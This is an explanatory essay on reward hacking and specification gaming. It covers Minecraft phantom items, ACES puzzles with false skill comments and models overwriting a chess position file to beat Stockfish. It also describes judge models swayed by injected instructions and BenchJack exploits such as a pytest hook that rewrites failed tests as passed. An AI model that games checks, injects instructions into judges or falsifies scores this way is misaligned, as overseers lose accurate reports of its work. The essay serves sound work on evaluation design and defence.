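Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for cases where two rewards that each lead to good behaviour alone lead to bad behaviour when combined. They have some evidence that the reward for messages was good by itself. Agents trained only on the game's score killed their own pet in 99% of games, because doing so adds to the score, while agents trained only on messages killed it in 33%. But the Oracle reward was flawed from the start, and it looked harmless alone because an agent trained only on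 it was too weak to find the flaw.

Better exploration doesn't always lead to the trick, either. The researchers reworded the prompt they gave Llama 2, asking it to comment on its uncertainty and replacing "descriptions" with "messages". The agent trained on the resulting preferences went down into the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The scoring rule was the same in both experiments, so a designer who had tried only the second prompt could easily have concluded that the rule was sound.

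### The crafting table that wasn't there

In Minecraft, players gather materials and combine them into tools, which they need in order to gather better materials. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained a model at OpenAI to imitate the people in about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos. They called the result the foundation model. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes skilled players more than twenty. Since an agent would hardly ever get that far by chance, they also gave it points for each item it obtained along the way:

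| Items | Points available |
|---|---|
| Logs, planks, sticks | 3 |
| Crafting table | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace | 4 |
| Coal, torches | 4 |
| Iron ore, iron ingots, iron pickaxe | 12 |
| Diamonds | 2⅔ each, no limit |
| Diamond pickaxes | 8 each, no limit |

In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published a new account of what went wrong in some of this training. Minecraft has a recipe book in which players click on an item they want to craft. If a player clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the game fills in the crafting grid, the item can appear in the inventory without being crafted. The game doesn't count this as crafting or use up any materials, and the player can't use the item. But the reward function counted the item as obtained when it appeared, so the agent still received the reward.

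The agent learned to get a phantom crafting table this way, but players need a real one to make a pickaxe. The reward function probably made things worse by giving a point for only one crafting table. That point was meant to lead the agent from planks to a pickaxe, but once the agent had received it for the phantom, making a real table would have earned nothing by itself.

As in NetHack, the right information was available in the game. A rule that counted crafting events would have given no reward for the phantom item. Checking the inventory is more convenient because the same check also works for mined items, such as diamonds.

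It is less clear how much damage phantom crafting did. The researchers told Dharna and colleagues they thought it was the main reason agents trained directly from the foundation model failed to learn even the steps before a pickaxe. However, the 2022 paper by Baker and colleagues reports that such an agent mined iron ore and made furnaces but failed to smelt iron. It suggests that the foundation model smelted iron too rarely for the agent to learn from the occasional success. Mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, and therefore a working crafting table, so phantom tables can't have blocked that agent completely. The two accounts may describe different training runs.

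### When a false record stops paying

The phantom tables did not appear when reinforcement learning started from the "early-game model", which was the foundation model after further imitation training on videos of people starting a new world. Those players routinely make and use crafting tables, and the early-game model made 2.5 times as many as the foundation model even before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, it made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

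The researchers' explanation is that this agent already knew enough about crafting to use a real table. If it found the glitch, it could collect a quick point but would end the episode with a lower total.

Under the scoring listed above, a phantom crafting table and a real one are each worth 1 point, but the real one gives access to another 20, before counting any diamonds. Let V be these later points, p the share of them that the agent can expect to earn with a real table, and c the points it gives up by spending extra time and materials on a real table. The real table is the better choice only if pV is greater than c. For an agent that has never made a pickaxe, p is close to zero, so the phantom is better even if a real table takes only slightly more time and materials. If p is 10%, the real table is better unless c is more than 2 points.

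Training discounted future rewards by 0.1% per action, and the agent took 20 actions a second, so points that came later were worth less. Skilled players make their first wooden tools about 420 actions after their first crafting table, so when the agent makes the table, the point for the wooden pickaxe is worth 0.66. A point that comes 5,000 actions later is worth less than 0.01. The pickaxe therefore gives the agent much more reason to make a real table than the distant diamonds do.

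This explanation fits the results, but Baker and colleagues didn't test it separately. They also ran each kind of training only once, so the difference between the two models could be partly luck.

If the explanation is right, a false record stops being worthwhile when the agent needs the real thing to earn later points and is good enough to earn them. The Oracle task gives no reward for what the agent does after finding the Oracle, so even an agent that is extremely good at NetHack could still score highest by eating the mold.

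Even in Minecraft, the protection doesn't cover the last item, the diamond pickaxe. No other item in the reward function requires one, and the agent gets 8 points for each, without limit. If the glitch worked for diamond pickaxes, an agent could collect phantom ones for the rest of the episode without losing anything. Dharna and colleagues don't report that this happened.

### A person reading the display

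People can also misread a display. In a 2017 experiment, which Dharna and colleagues retell from an OpenAI blog post, researchers wanted a robot hand to learn to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short video clips, all filmed from one angle, and chose the clip that looked closer to success. The algorithm learned a reward from their choices. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be holding something it wasn't touching. Like the bucket in the tomato-watering gridworld, this changed what was seen without completing the task.

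The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. This is similar to the sober rule in NetHack, because people still judged the picture but were harder to fool in this way.

A physical robot has no game engine that records whether it is holding the object. A designer has to add another measurement, such as a second camera at a right angle to the first, and then check whether the robot can produce a false reading there too. For example, a pressure sensor in the fingers would also respond if the hand squeezed its own fingers together.

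## Work that carries its own label: the ACES puzzle generator and judge models

Language models now do much of the judging that people did in the robot-hand experiment. A judge model may grade a piece of work, pick the better of two answers, or sort work into categories. The simulated courier's log was separate from its parcels, but an agent that produces text can include claims about its work in the text itself, where the judge will read both.

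### How ACES filled its archive

Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, describe ACES, a system that writes Python puzzles meant to be both hard and varied. Each puzzle is a short function that checks an answer, and solving it means writing a program whose output passes the check. To measure variety, the researchers listed 20 programming skills, such as sorting, graph theory and recursion (in which a function calls itself). Each combination of skills has its own cell in an archive. With at most five skills per puzzle there are 21,700 cells, and ACES tries to fill as many as it can:

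1. It picks a target cell at random, finds the three nearest cells that already hold puzzles, and takes one puzzle from each.
2. A language model, the generator, sees these three examples with their skills and writes five new puzzles that should require the target skills.
3. Another model tries to solve each new puzzle 50 times. ACES discards any puzzle that the model never solves. For the rest, the difficulty is 100 minus the percentage of successful attempts.
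4. A third model, the labeller, decides which skills the puzzle requires, and ACES files it in that cell, where it can serve as an example for later puzzles.

In early experiments, the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the target skills in their descriptions. In a fuller account, Dharna and colleagues report that this happened during an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to test its effect. The researchers had cut the initial archive to three puzzles. The generator began its code with a comment, which Python ignores, that listed skills the puzzle supposedly needed, such as tree traversal or string manipulation. The code itself was simple and unrelated to those skills. The labeller repeated the skills in the comment, so most of the cells filled up and the archive looked far more varied than it was.

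ACES doesn't retrain the generator, so the habit had to spread through the examples. Under the published rules, if a cell holds several puzzles, ACES picks the hardest about 148 times as often as the easiest, so an easy puzzle with an accurate label will rarely be used as an example. But an easy puzzle falsely labeled with a rare combination of skills can end up alone in its cell. ACES then uses it every time it draws on that cell, giving the generator an example that got its place just by listing the skills.

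Starting from three puzzles probably made this worse. ACES normally starts with 155 puzzles from an existing dataset, so most of the early examples have sound labels. With only three, the generator would soon have been learning mainly from its own output.

The first false comment could easily have been an accident. The published prompt lists the skills next to each example and asks for a short description of each new puzzle, so a language model could copy the requested skills into the description just because such text usually appears there.

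### Hiding the claim from the labeller

The two accounts of the repair differ. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers showed the labeller only the code. In the ACES paper, a separate model that isn't given the target skills reads the puzzle and a working solution, then writes a new description. The labeller receives all three. Either way, the generator's description no longer reaches the labeller. The second version would still fail if a false comment remained in the code, because both models would read it.

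The labeller still makes mistakes. When Pourcel and colleagues checked it on 60 puzzles, 71% of the skills it named were correct, and it found 75% of the skills present. These errors matter less than the earlier ones because there is no particular reason for them to match what the generator was aiming for.

Hiding comments also hides honest ones, which can explain what obscure code is for. Code can also mislead without comments. An agent could give a function a name that suggests dynamic programming when it only returns a constant, or include a recursive function that never runs.

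### Rainbow Teaming: an evaluator that fails without a false claim

A search can also defeat an evaluator with outputs that make no claims. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches for many different prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, partly so that developers can train models to resist them. This system also fills a grid, with ten kinds of risk on one side and ten styles of attack on the other. One model rewrites existing prompts, the target model answers the new versions, and an evaluator decides whether each new version replaces the prompt in its cell.

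At first, the evaluator was a classifier that estimated how likely an answer was to be unsafe. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search produced prompts so unlike ordinary text that they confused the classifier as well as the target. The classifier rated safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work.

The ACES repair would not have helped here, because there was no false description to remove. The classifier made errors on unusual text, and the search selected for those errors. Suppose a classifier gives a near-certain "unsafe" rating to one safe answer in 100. A search that tries 2,000 prompts, all with safe answers, will find about 20 of these errors and keep them because they have the highest scores.

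The researchers replaced the score with a comparison. A judge model reads the answers to the new prompt and the stored one, and picks the more unsafe answer. It does this several times, with the answers in both orders because judge models can favour an answer for its place in the order, and the majority decides.

One advantage is that a comparison has no maximum. A probability can't exceed 1, so once a prompt has wrongly scored 1, no later prompt can score higher and replace it. In a comparison, the stored prompt has to beat each new one to keep its place, so the judge has repeated chances to correct a mistake.

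Samvelyan and colleagues also tested scoring against comparison. The version that used scores from a classifier called Llama Guard did better than the comparison version when Llama Guard measured the results, but worse when GPT-4 did. Neither version had optimised for GPT-4's verdict, so this is good evidence that the scoring version had exploited Llama Guard's errors. It is weaker evidence that comparisons work better in general, because the comparison version also used a different model as its judge.

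Llama Guard agreed with people on 78% of a sample of 100 prompts and answers, close to the 83% rate at which people agreed with each other. But average agreement is weak evidence of how well an evaluator handles the rare cases that a search will find and keep.

Comparisons can fail too. In 2024, researchers won most of the automatic comparisons on a popular benchmark with a program that returned the same specially written text to every question.

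### How far claims and instructions sway newer judges

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) is the closest later test of the ACES problem. The researchers asked judge models whether pieces of code were correct, then added misleading cues that left the code's behaviour unchanged and asked again. The cues included statements that the code was correct, appeals to authority, misleading descriptions of the task, renamed variables and needless complexity. In one example, a judge rejected a faulty program, then accepted it after the researchers added an appeal to authority. Every judge they tested was highly susceptible, in all five programming languages. Some cues also made judges reject correct code.

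*Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judge models for software engineering, gives a standard for such tests: a change that doesn't affect the meaning of the work shouldn't affect the verdict. The audit also cites an earlier finding that redundant code can sway judges even when it doesn't change what the program does.

An agent can also tell the judge to give it a high mark, which is called prompt injection. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this among eight recurring flaws in the benchmarks used to test agents.

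*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) compares the marks a language model gave school essays with and without an added instruction of this kind. The instruction raised the mark by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. These figures are for a grading prompt with no protection against such instructions.

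Results also vary a lot between models. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of papers from three machine-learning conference venues. The researchers hid instructions in the files where human readers wouldn't see them. With Gemini models and GPT-4o-mini as reviewers, 65–76% of the papers that originally scored low rose above the acceptance threshold. Models in the GPT-5 family were much more resistant.

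Some of that difference may come from how generously the models score papers. Without any attack, the Gemini models rated papers well above the human scores, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini rated them below. If a model scores generously, a small increase may be enough to move a weak paper past the acceptance threshold. The average change in score would therefore measure susceptibility better than the share of papers that cross the threshold.

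In the hidden-text attack, the page looks normal but the attacker has altered the text underneath, which is roughly the reverse of the NetHack trick. Giving the model an image of the page should therefore remove the hidden instruction, but not one printed in plain view.

### What the defences leave open

For code, three defences are fairly easy to apply: stripping out comments, telling the judge to treat the submission as data, and running the code while recording which parts execute. Each leaves something open:

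| What the agent adds | Comments stripped | Code marked as data | Code run and traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment claiming a skill | Removed | Judge may still believe it | Doesn't affect the trace |
| Comment instructing the judge | Removed | Less likely to work | Doesn't affect the trace |
| Misleading function name | Remains | Judge may still believe it | Doesn't affect the trace |
| Recursive function that never runs | Remains | Judge may still count it | Trace shows it never ran |

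Stripping comments works only because a program runs the same without them. In an essay or a research paper, the prose is the work, so the designer can't delete it.

The essay-grading researchers suggest marking an essay as data by putting it between delimiters and telling the model not to follow any instructions inside. They also suggest a separate step to detect injected instructions. But the comments in ACES were false statements rather than instructions, and a judge can correctly treat a statement as data and still believe it. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* tried to reduce the effect of its cues, but the judges remained vulnerable.

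Showing the judge too little can make its feedback harmful. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied what judge models saw on seven public benchmarks. Across three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, what the judge saw mattered more than which judge was used. In both instruction following and question answering, when a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the material the answers had to respect, the answers ended up worse than the originals.

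So designers should hide the agent's claims about its work from the judge and keep the material the judge needs to check that work. For a programming task, this material is the requirements, the code and the results of tests that the agent can't alter. The judge may not need all of it. Kumar and colleagues found that about a tenth of the source text provided almost all of the benefit.

When a computer can check a fact about a puzzle, running the code means a judge doesn't have to trust the description. A puzzle in the appendix to the ACES paper shows why this is useful. Its description says that it checks for a perfect square in a list and tests whether that square is "divisible by n", where n is the answer. The code takes the first perfect square in the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is 1, and checks whether n is divisible by it. Every whole number is divisible by 1, so every whole number solves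 the puzzle. A labeller that reads the description could reasonably list number theory as a required skill, but trying a few random numbers would show that the puzzle doesn't require it.

A trace is less useful for deciding which skills a puzzle requires. It can show that one solution used recursion, but another solution might not need it, and an agent could add a pointless recursive call that would also appear in the trace. To test whether a skill is necessary, a designer would have to look for solutions that work without it.

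In ACES, the generator also writes the function that decides whether an answer is right. Pourcel and colleagues point out that it could write one that ignores the answer and returns "correct" at random with a 1 in 50 chance. The solving model would then have about a 64% chance of at least one success in its 50 attempts, which is enough for ACES to keep the puzzle. With exactly one success, the puzzle would get a difficulty of 98 out of 100. The researchers never saw this happen, and running a successful answer through the check just once more would expose the trick in 98% of cases.

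## Chess and other games whose state the player can edit

An agent that can edit the file where a game stores its position can write in a winning position, whereas the agent in NetHack had to wait for the game to draw a false Oracle. Alexander Bondarenko, Denis Volk, Dmitrii Volkov and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research reported language models doing this at chess in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025). Palisade studies how people might lose control of AI systems.

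### Winning by editing a text file

The researchers told each model to beat Stockfish, a chess engine (a program that chooses moves) far stronger than any human player. The models played Black. According to Fortune (2025), the models entered their moves through a shell, a command line that can also run programs and change files. One of those files stored the position of the pieces.

The Decoder reports that the file used FEN, a standard notation that describes a chessboard row by row. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for the number of empty squares in a row. White's back row at the start of a game is RNBQKBNR. Changing it to RNB1KBNR removes White's queen.

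That single character could be enough to win. Klein, in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, reports that models worked out that Stockfish would resign once it rated its own position 500 centipawns behind. A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn, and a queen is usually worth nine pawns, so an engine missing its queen is about 900 centipawns behind and resigns, giving Black the win.

Stockfish correctly evaluates the position it receives, but the agent can set that position (the record d in the first section) directly. The file shows where the pieces are but not how they got there.

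A stricter scorer could keep a list of moves and replay it from the starting position, which would show that nobody had captured the queen. But if the list is also in a file the agent can edit, the agent can write a false game made up entirely of legal moves, and the replay would find nothing wrong. The shortest win for Black takes only two moves, with White advancing two of the pawns near its king and Black's queen giving checkmate.

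A false record can also fail to help the agent that writes it. One position that Klein quotes from the study contains only the two kings and a black queen, which stands undefended next to White's king. White can take the queen and draw, so Stockfish would have no reason to resign.

### How often the models cheated

TIME reported that the researchers ran hundreds of games with each of seven models between 10 January and 13 February 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% of its games and never succeeded. Both are reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

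The other five models were o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview. None of them tried to cheat without a hint from the researchers, although Klein writes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "nearly never" did. With a hint, those two cheated more than two thirds of the time.

Accounts of the hint differ. Klein describes a prompt that called Stockfish "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an explicit hint that normal play would not succeed. The Decoder, in a report on early results, says the researchers specifically suggested hacking. The difference matters because a model that hacks at someone's suggestion is arguably following instructions, while one told only that its opponent is strong has come up with the idea itself.

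The 37% for o1-preview is an upper limit on how often it falsified the board, because the figure also includes other methods of cheating. According to Klein, the model overwrote the board, ran a second copy of Stockfish to choose its moves, and replaced the opposing Stockfish, presumably with a weaker engine. Only the first method falsifies the position. Using a second engine is still cheating, but the moves are legal. That method probably won few games, since an engine playing Black against its equal will mostly draw or lose.

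The rates are also approximate, Ladish told TIME, because developers change their models without notice. o1-preview hacked more often in preliminary tests than it did later, and the researchers left those early games out. They also thought they had underestimated R1, because heavy demand made DeepSeek's service unreliable and R1 had less time to think. With hundreds of games per model, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 37% and 11%, but model changes and R1's shorter thinking time might explain some of it.

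### Misread instructions or a willingness to cheat

The prompt instructed the models to win but did not forbid editing files. David Joerg of Chess.com told Klein that if you ask an AI to get from A to B without banning jetpacks, you shouldn't be surprised if it builds one. While losing one game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then changed the position file.

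That sentence supports both sides. The model distinguished winning fairly from winning in some other way, so it hadn't overlooked the rules. But it had found a literal reading of the prompt that allowed the edit. A person asked to win at chess would normally assume that rearranging the pieces against the rules doesn't count, and the researchers could reasonably expect a model trained on huge amounts of human writing to know this too.

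A related objection is that the environment encouraged cheating. The models had a shell, a file they could change and an opponent they couldn't beat. According to The Decoder, the researchers thought that calling the engine "powerful" was enough to make o1-preview manipulate files. One reply is that o1 and o3-mini never hacked, so the environment alone can't explain the behaviour. But TIME notes that OpenAI may have fixed this narrow problem without making the newer models more honest in general.

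To separate these explanations, researchers could leave the files as they are and compare three prompts: one that doesn't mention files, one with a rule that only legal moves count, and one that allows any method, including editing the board. Ambiguity is a good explanation if a model edits the board under the first and third prompts but not the second. It isn't if the model edits the board under all three. The third prompt is needed to test whether the model can edit the board at all, because a model that never finds the file would otherwise look honest.

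It would also help to ask the model how it won. An agent that believes editing is allowed has no reason to hide it.

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran part of this experiment on newer models, though mainly with a different kind of cheating. They repeated a chess evaluation that Dean Valentine published for Goodhart Labs, in which the agent can reach a chess engine and cheats by using it to search for moves. In the original prompt, the evaluators said they wanted to measure the agent's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". Phan and colleagues changed the stated aim to measuring its "chess ability with other players".

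With the original sentence, GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. With the new one, the rates fell to 15% and 0%. Each rate comes from only 20 games, but GPT-6 Astra's drop from 18 games to 3 is far too large to be luck, and Claude Fable 5.1's drop from 6 to 0 probably is too.

The change altered the task's stated purpose but not its difficulty, since the opponent was still Stockfish. Phan and colleagues argue that the original sentence set an impossible goal and left the agent unsure what the evaluators wanted. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat a high rate under one prompt as a fixed property of a model. Palisade's prompt had the same weakness.

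Phan and colleagues also built their own chess and Go tests, which start from positions the agent can win. The prompt describes a tournament meant to evaluate the agent's playing ability. Agents can't use a shell, but they have tools for changing files, and edits to the game or the opponent take effect. The researchers count these edits as cheating, along with requests for engine help. They then added one of two reminders to the prompt:

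| Model | No reminder (chess and Go) | Told to do its own work (chess only) | "Don't cheat!" (chess only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 73% | 87% |

The first column includes Go, so the size of each drop is uncertain, but the role of ambiguity clearly differs between models. Ambiguity could explain all of GPT-6 Astra's cheating at chess, because Astra stopped when the prompt ruled cheating out, but it can't explain most of Gemini 3.8 Flash's, which continued in 26 of 30 positions after an explicit ban.

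Phan and colleagues generally prefer prompts that don't state the ban, since people don't list every form of dishonesty when they assign work, and stating a ban may signal that someone is checking. Their data give little support to the second reason. Across the benchmark, agents that said they suspected an honesty test cheated in 74.6% of episodes, compared with 62.3% for the rest. This comparison mixes different models and tasks, so it doesn't show that suspicion causes cheating, but it gives no sign that suspicion prevents it.

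A model's cheating rate also depends on the software around it, including its tools and prompt. When Phan and colleagues replaced the developers' own agent software with a general-purpose program, Muse Spark 1.3's cheating rate in the board games rose from 50% to 94% and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 25% to 57.5%, while Kimi K3's fell from 30.6% to 13.9%.

### Text games with planted exploits

The Palisade researchers used a language model to judge whether an agent had cheated, and so did Phan and colleagues in their own board games. Judge models make mistakes and are expensive to run on thousands of long logs. Roth and colleagues avoided both problems in their text games, because a simple program could detect any use of the exploits they had planted.

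They started with TextArena, an existing collection of text games, and put a software layer called a wrapper between the agent and each game. The wrapper adds a simulated file system with commands for listing, reading, moving, writing, encrypting and decrypting files. Most of the files are harmless, but some contain an exploit. The wrapper checks every command against a list of forbidden actions. Each game's scoring rule stays the same.

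The twelve models played 21 games, with five runs of three consecutive games for each model and setting. These are the shares of runs in which a model used an exploit at least once:

| Exploit | Games | Average of the 12 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file containing the solution | 11 single-player | 12.7% | 0%, 56.3% |
| Use a bug in the game's code | 5 single-player | 34.8% | 8%, 50% |
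| Read the opponent's instructions | 8 two-player | 17.5% | 0%, 60% |
| Write text that the opponent will see | 8 two-player | 3.8% | 0%, 31.4% |

The bugs are the only exploit that every model used. In Wordle, for example, the code accepts guesses that are too short and fills in the missing letters from the secret word. If the secret word is CRANE, a guess of B becomes BRANE, and a guess of C wins immediately. This is gaming, since the program accepts the guess. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have triggered a bug without understanding it.

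None of the four exploits lets the agent edit the board or the score, so these rates don't measure how often the same models would falsify a chess position. The closest is writing to the opponent, in a game where two players negotiate how to split two dollars. Gemini 3.1 Pro found a file whose contents the game adds to the opponent's input each turn, and planned to write an instruction there to accept any offer, even $0.00. If this worked, the game would correctly record a real agreement, so the exploit is more like replacing Stockfish with a weaker engine than overwriting the board.

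Seven of the twelve models never wrote to the opponent, and four others did so in less than 6% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for most of the average.

A low hacking rate doesn't always mean a model is unwilling to hack. In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues varied how well they hid the Wordle solution. When the prompt gave the file's location, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 used it in every run. When the models had to look for the file, even in their own home folder, neither ever used it. The chess results for weaker models have the same problem. According to The Decoder, some models in Palisade's early tests couldn't produce a coherent chess strategy, so their failure to hack is little evidence of honesty.

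For most models and games, exploit rates also rose as difficulty increased. Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, and the Tower of Hanoi, a stacking puzzle, by raising the number of disks from three to seven. By contrast, telling a model that another would replace it if it lost changed the rates only slightly, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under this threat.

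Automatic detection can show that an agent opened a file, but not why. Roth and colleagues give two reasons to think the models usually knew they were cheating. Some models wrote that they were cheating or exploiting a bug, which is fairly strong evidence. Also, when models played ten games of Wordle in a row, those that had cheated once almost always cheated again. The repetition makes an accident unlikely, but a model that wrongly believed it was allowed to read the file would also read it again. Most of the prompts listed the file commands without saying which files were off limits.

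### Keeping the board on the server

Designers of online games have long had to deal with players who can edit the state of a game, because a player who owns the computer can change the game program, its memory and any message it sends. The usual rule is that the server must not accept a position or a score from the player's machine. In this design, called an authoritative server, the machine sends only the player's inputs, and the server checks them, updates its own copy of the game and works out the result.

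In online chess, the player's machine sends a move such as "knight from g1 to f3". The server checks that it is this player's turn and that the move is legal in the position it has stored. The player can edit the board on their own screen, but the opponent and the server will continue from the stored position. In Palisade's set-up, the agent could change the server's copy.

The same approach works for a single-player game with an online leaderboard. If the player's machine reports a lap time of one second, the server can't check it. If the machine instead sends every steering and braking input, the server can rerun the race and measure the time itself. Separate verifiers apply the same idea to coding tasks.

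The agent can still see everything it needs without write access to the game state. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), models play through a fixed set of actions, one of which returns a list of legal moves. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the position in FEN, its result against an opponent that moved at random improved by over 15%, to 95%. If Palisade had been trying to measure chess skill, its mistake would have been letting the agent write to the FEN file that the game used, since showing the agent a copy would have been harmless.

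An authoritative server guarantees that the moves and the result are real, but a player can still copy the moves from an engine. Chess websites keep the board on their own servers and still have to look for this kind of cheating. Kassa Korley of Chess.com described that work to Klein as detecting "inhuman play". For a language model, the better defence is to keep engines out of its reach, because there is no reason to expect its honest play to look human.

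## Coding benchmarks that trust test results from the agent's own environment

A coding benchmark usually has to run the agent's code to find out whether it works, and code that runs in the same environment as the tests may be able to change the results. A chess server, by contrast, can check a move without running anything the player wrote.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench gives an agent the source code of an open-source project and a description of a real bug. The agent submits a patch, which is a list of changes to the project's files. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version with 500 tasks, scores the patch in four steps:

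1. The harness (the benchmark's control program) applies the patch inside a Docker container, a sandbox that holds the project and the software it needs.
2. The harness restores the official versions of the test files on its list, so an agent gains nothing by editing those.
3. A testing tool, usually pytest, runs the tests in the container and prints whether each one passed.
4. The harness reads this log. The patch counts as a solution if it passes the tests that the bug used to break, as well as the tests that already worked.

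In the notation of the first section, the log is the record d, and the testing tool is part of the recording process h. The agent can't write to the log directly, but its patch can change how the testing tool behaves.

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed this in May 2026. When pytest starts, it loads a configuration file from the project's top folder if there is one. This file can contain hooks, which are functions that pytest calls at set moments, such as when it records a test result. Developers normally use hooks for things like adding detail to a report.

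If the agent's patch adds a configuration file of this kind, step 2 doesn't change it, because the file isn't on the harness's list of tests. Pytest then loads the file, and a hook in it can change every "failed" to "passed" before pytest prints the results. Nine lines of code were enough to get credit for all 500 tasks without fixing any bugs. The harness ran the official tests and correctly counted the passes in the log.

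### Eight kinds of flaw

The exploit was the starting example for BenchJack, a system that Wang and colleagues built to search benchmarks for such flaws automatically. They first reviewed reward-hacking incidents that other people had reported, and sorted the causes into eight classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment | SkillsBench runs the agent and the tests in one container |
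| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public code repository holds 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Remote code execution | The evaluator runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench could run a submitted database answer as Python |
| Prompt injection | A judge model can take the agent's answer for instructions | WebArena put the answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to mark it off |
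| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts any answer that contains the right text | On some WebArena tasks, a list of all the numbers up to 999 was a correct answer |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring code skips a check or gives credit after an error | Terminal-Bench counted an empty list of test results as a pass |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer relies on a log or file that the agent can influence | FrontierSWE read the score from a file the agent could write |
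| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't need | AgentBench gave a container control over the host's other containers |

A coding benchmark can be exploited when it trusts output that the agent can write. In FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long programming tasks, the verifier runs in the same sandbox where the agent worked. The verifier writes the score to a file, and a program outside the sandbox reads it. An agent can write a perfect score to that file before the verifier starts. If the verifier then crashes before the scoring step, the agent's score becomes the official result.

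The agent doesn't have to interfere with any test here, because the outside program can't determine which component wrote the file and doesn't recompute the score. OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer, has a milder version of the problem. For about 300 of its 369 tasks, the grader inspects files or command output from the agent's own virtual machine, so an agent can often produce the expected file without doing the intended work.

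The classes overlap, so the number of flaws in each is a rough guide at best. Wang and colleagues put the SWE-bench Verified flaw under trusting untrusted output in their main results, under isolation failure in one appendix, and under evaluation logic gaps as well in another. The classes are more useful as a checklist, and the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that submits nothing and see whether it scores points on any task.

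### Ten benchmarks, almost no work done

BenchJack directs a coding agent (Claude Code, in these experiments) through three stages. The agent first works out how the benchmark computes its scores and where the agent's output enters the calculation. It then searches for each class of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it, and improves it until the score stops rising.

The exploit had to go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. It could not change the benchmark beforehand. A small program with prepared replies took the model's place, so the exploit did not depend on a language model cheating.

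BenchJack found a working exploit for all ten benchmarks. In a second experiment, another coding agent repaired each benchmark, and BenchJack attacked the repaired version:

| Benchmark | Tasks exploited at first | Tasks exploited after one repair |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 (100%) |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 (99%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 (95%) |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 (90%) |
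| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 (80%) |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 (69%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 (23%) |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 (15%) |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 (8%) |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 (6%) |

Wang and colleagues describe the first scores as near-perfect on all ten benchmarks except AgentBench. They also report 219 distinct flaws across the ten. The flaw count is less certain than the exploit results because the auditing agent identified the flaws itself, while an exploit had to run and raise a score.

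Two of the nine near-perfect scores came mainly from finding the answers. MLE-bench sets machine-learning competitions with a hidden portion of the data. Its code split the data with a fixed random seed, so an agent could download the public dataset, repeat the split, and recover the hidden labels. In WebArena, where agents use websites, the browser could open a local file containing the reference answers.

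Another weakness of the WebArena figure is that the program standing in for the agent's model also answered the requests meant for the judge model, and it always approved. An agent couldn't do that in a normal run. But a real judge would probably have approved the reference answer if an agent had submitted it, so I wouldn't expect the figure to be much lower with one.

### Why some benchmarks could not be patched

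The repairs nearly always stopped the original exploit, but in most cases BenchJack then found another. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half only on AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena, so Wang and colleagues continued with these four. After three rounds of repair and attack, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on OSWorld or WebArena.

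The paper summarises this as a fall from near 100% to under 10%. That is accurate for three of the four, but AgentBench started at 33%. A rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit.

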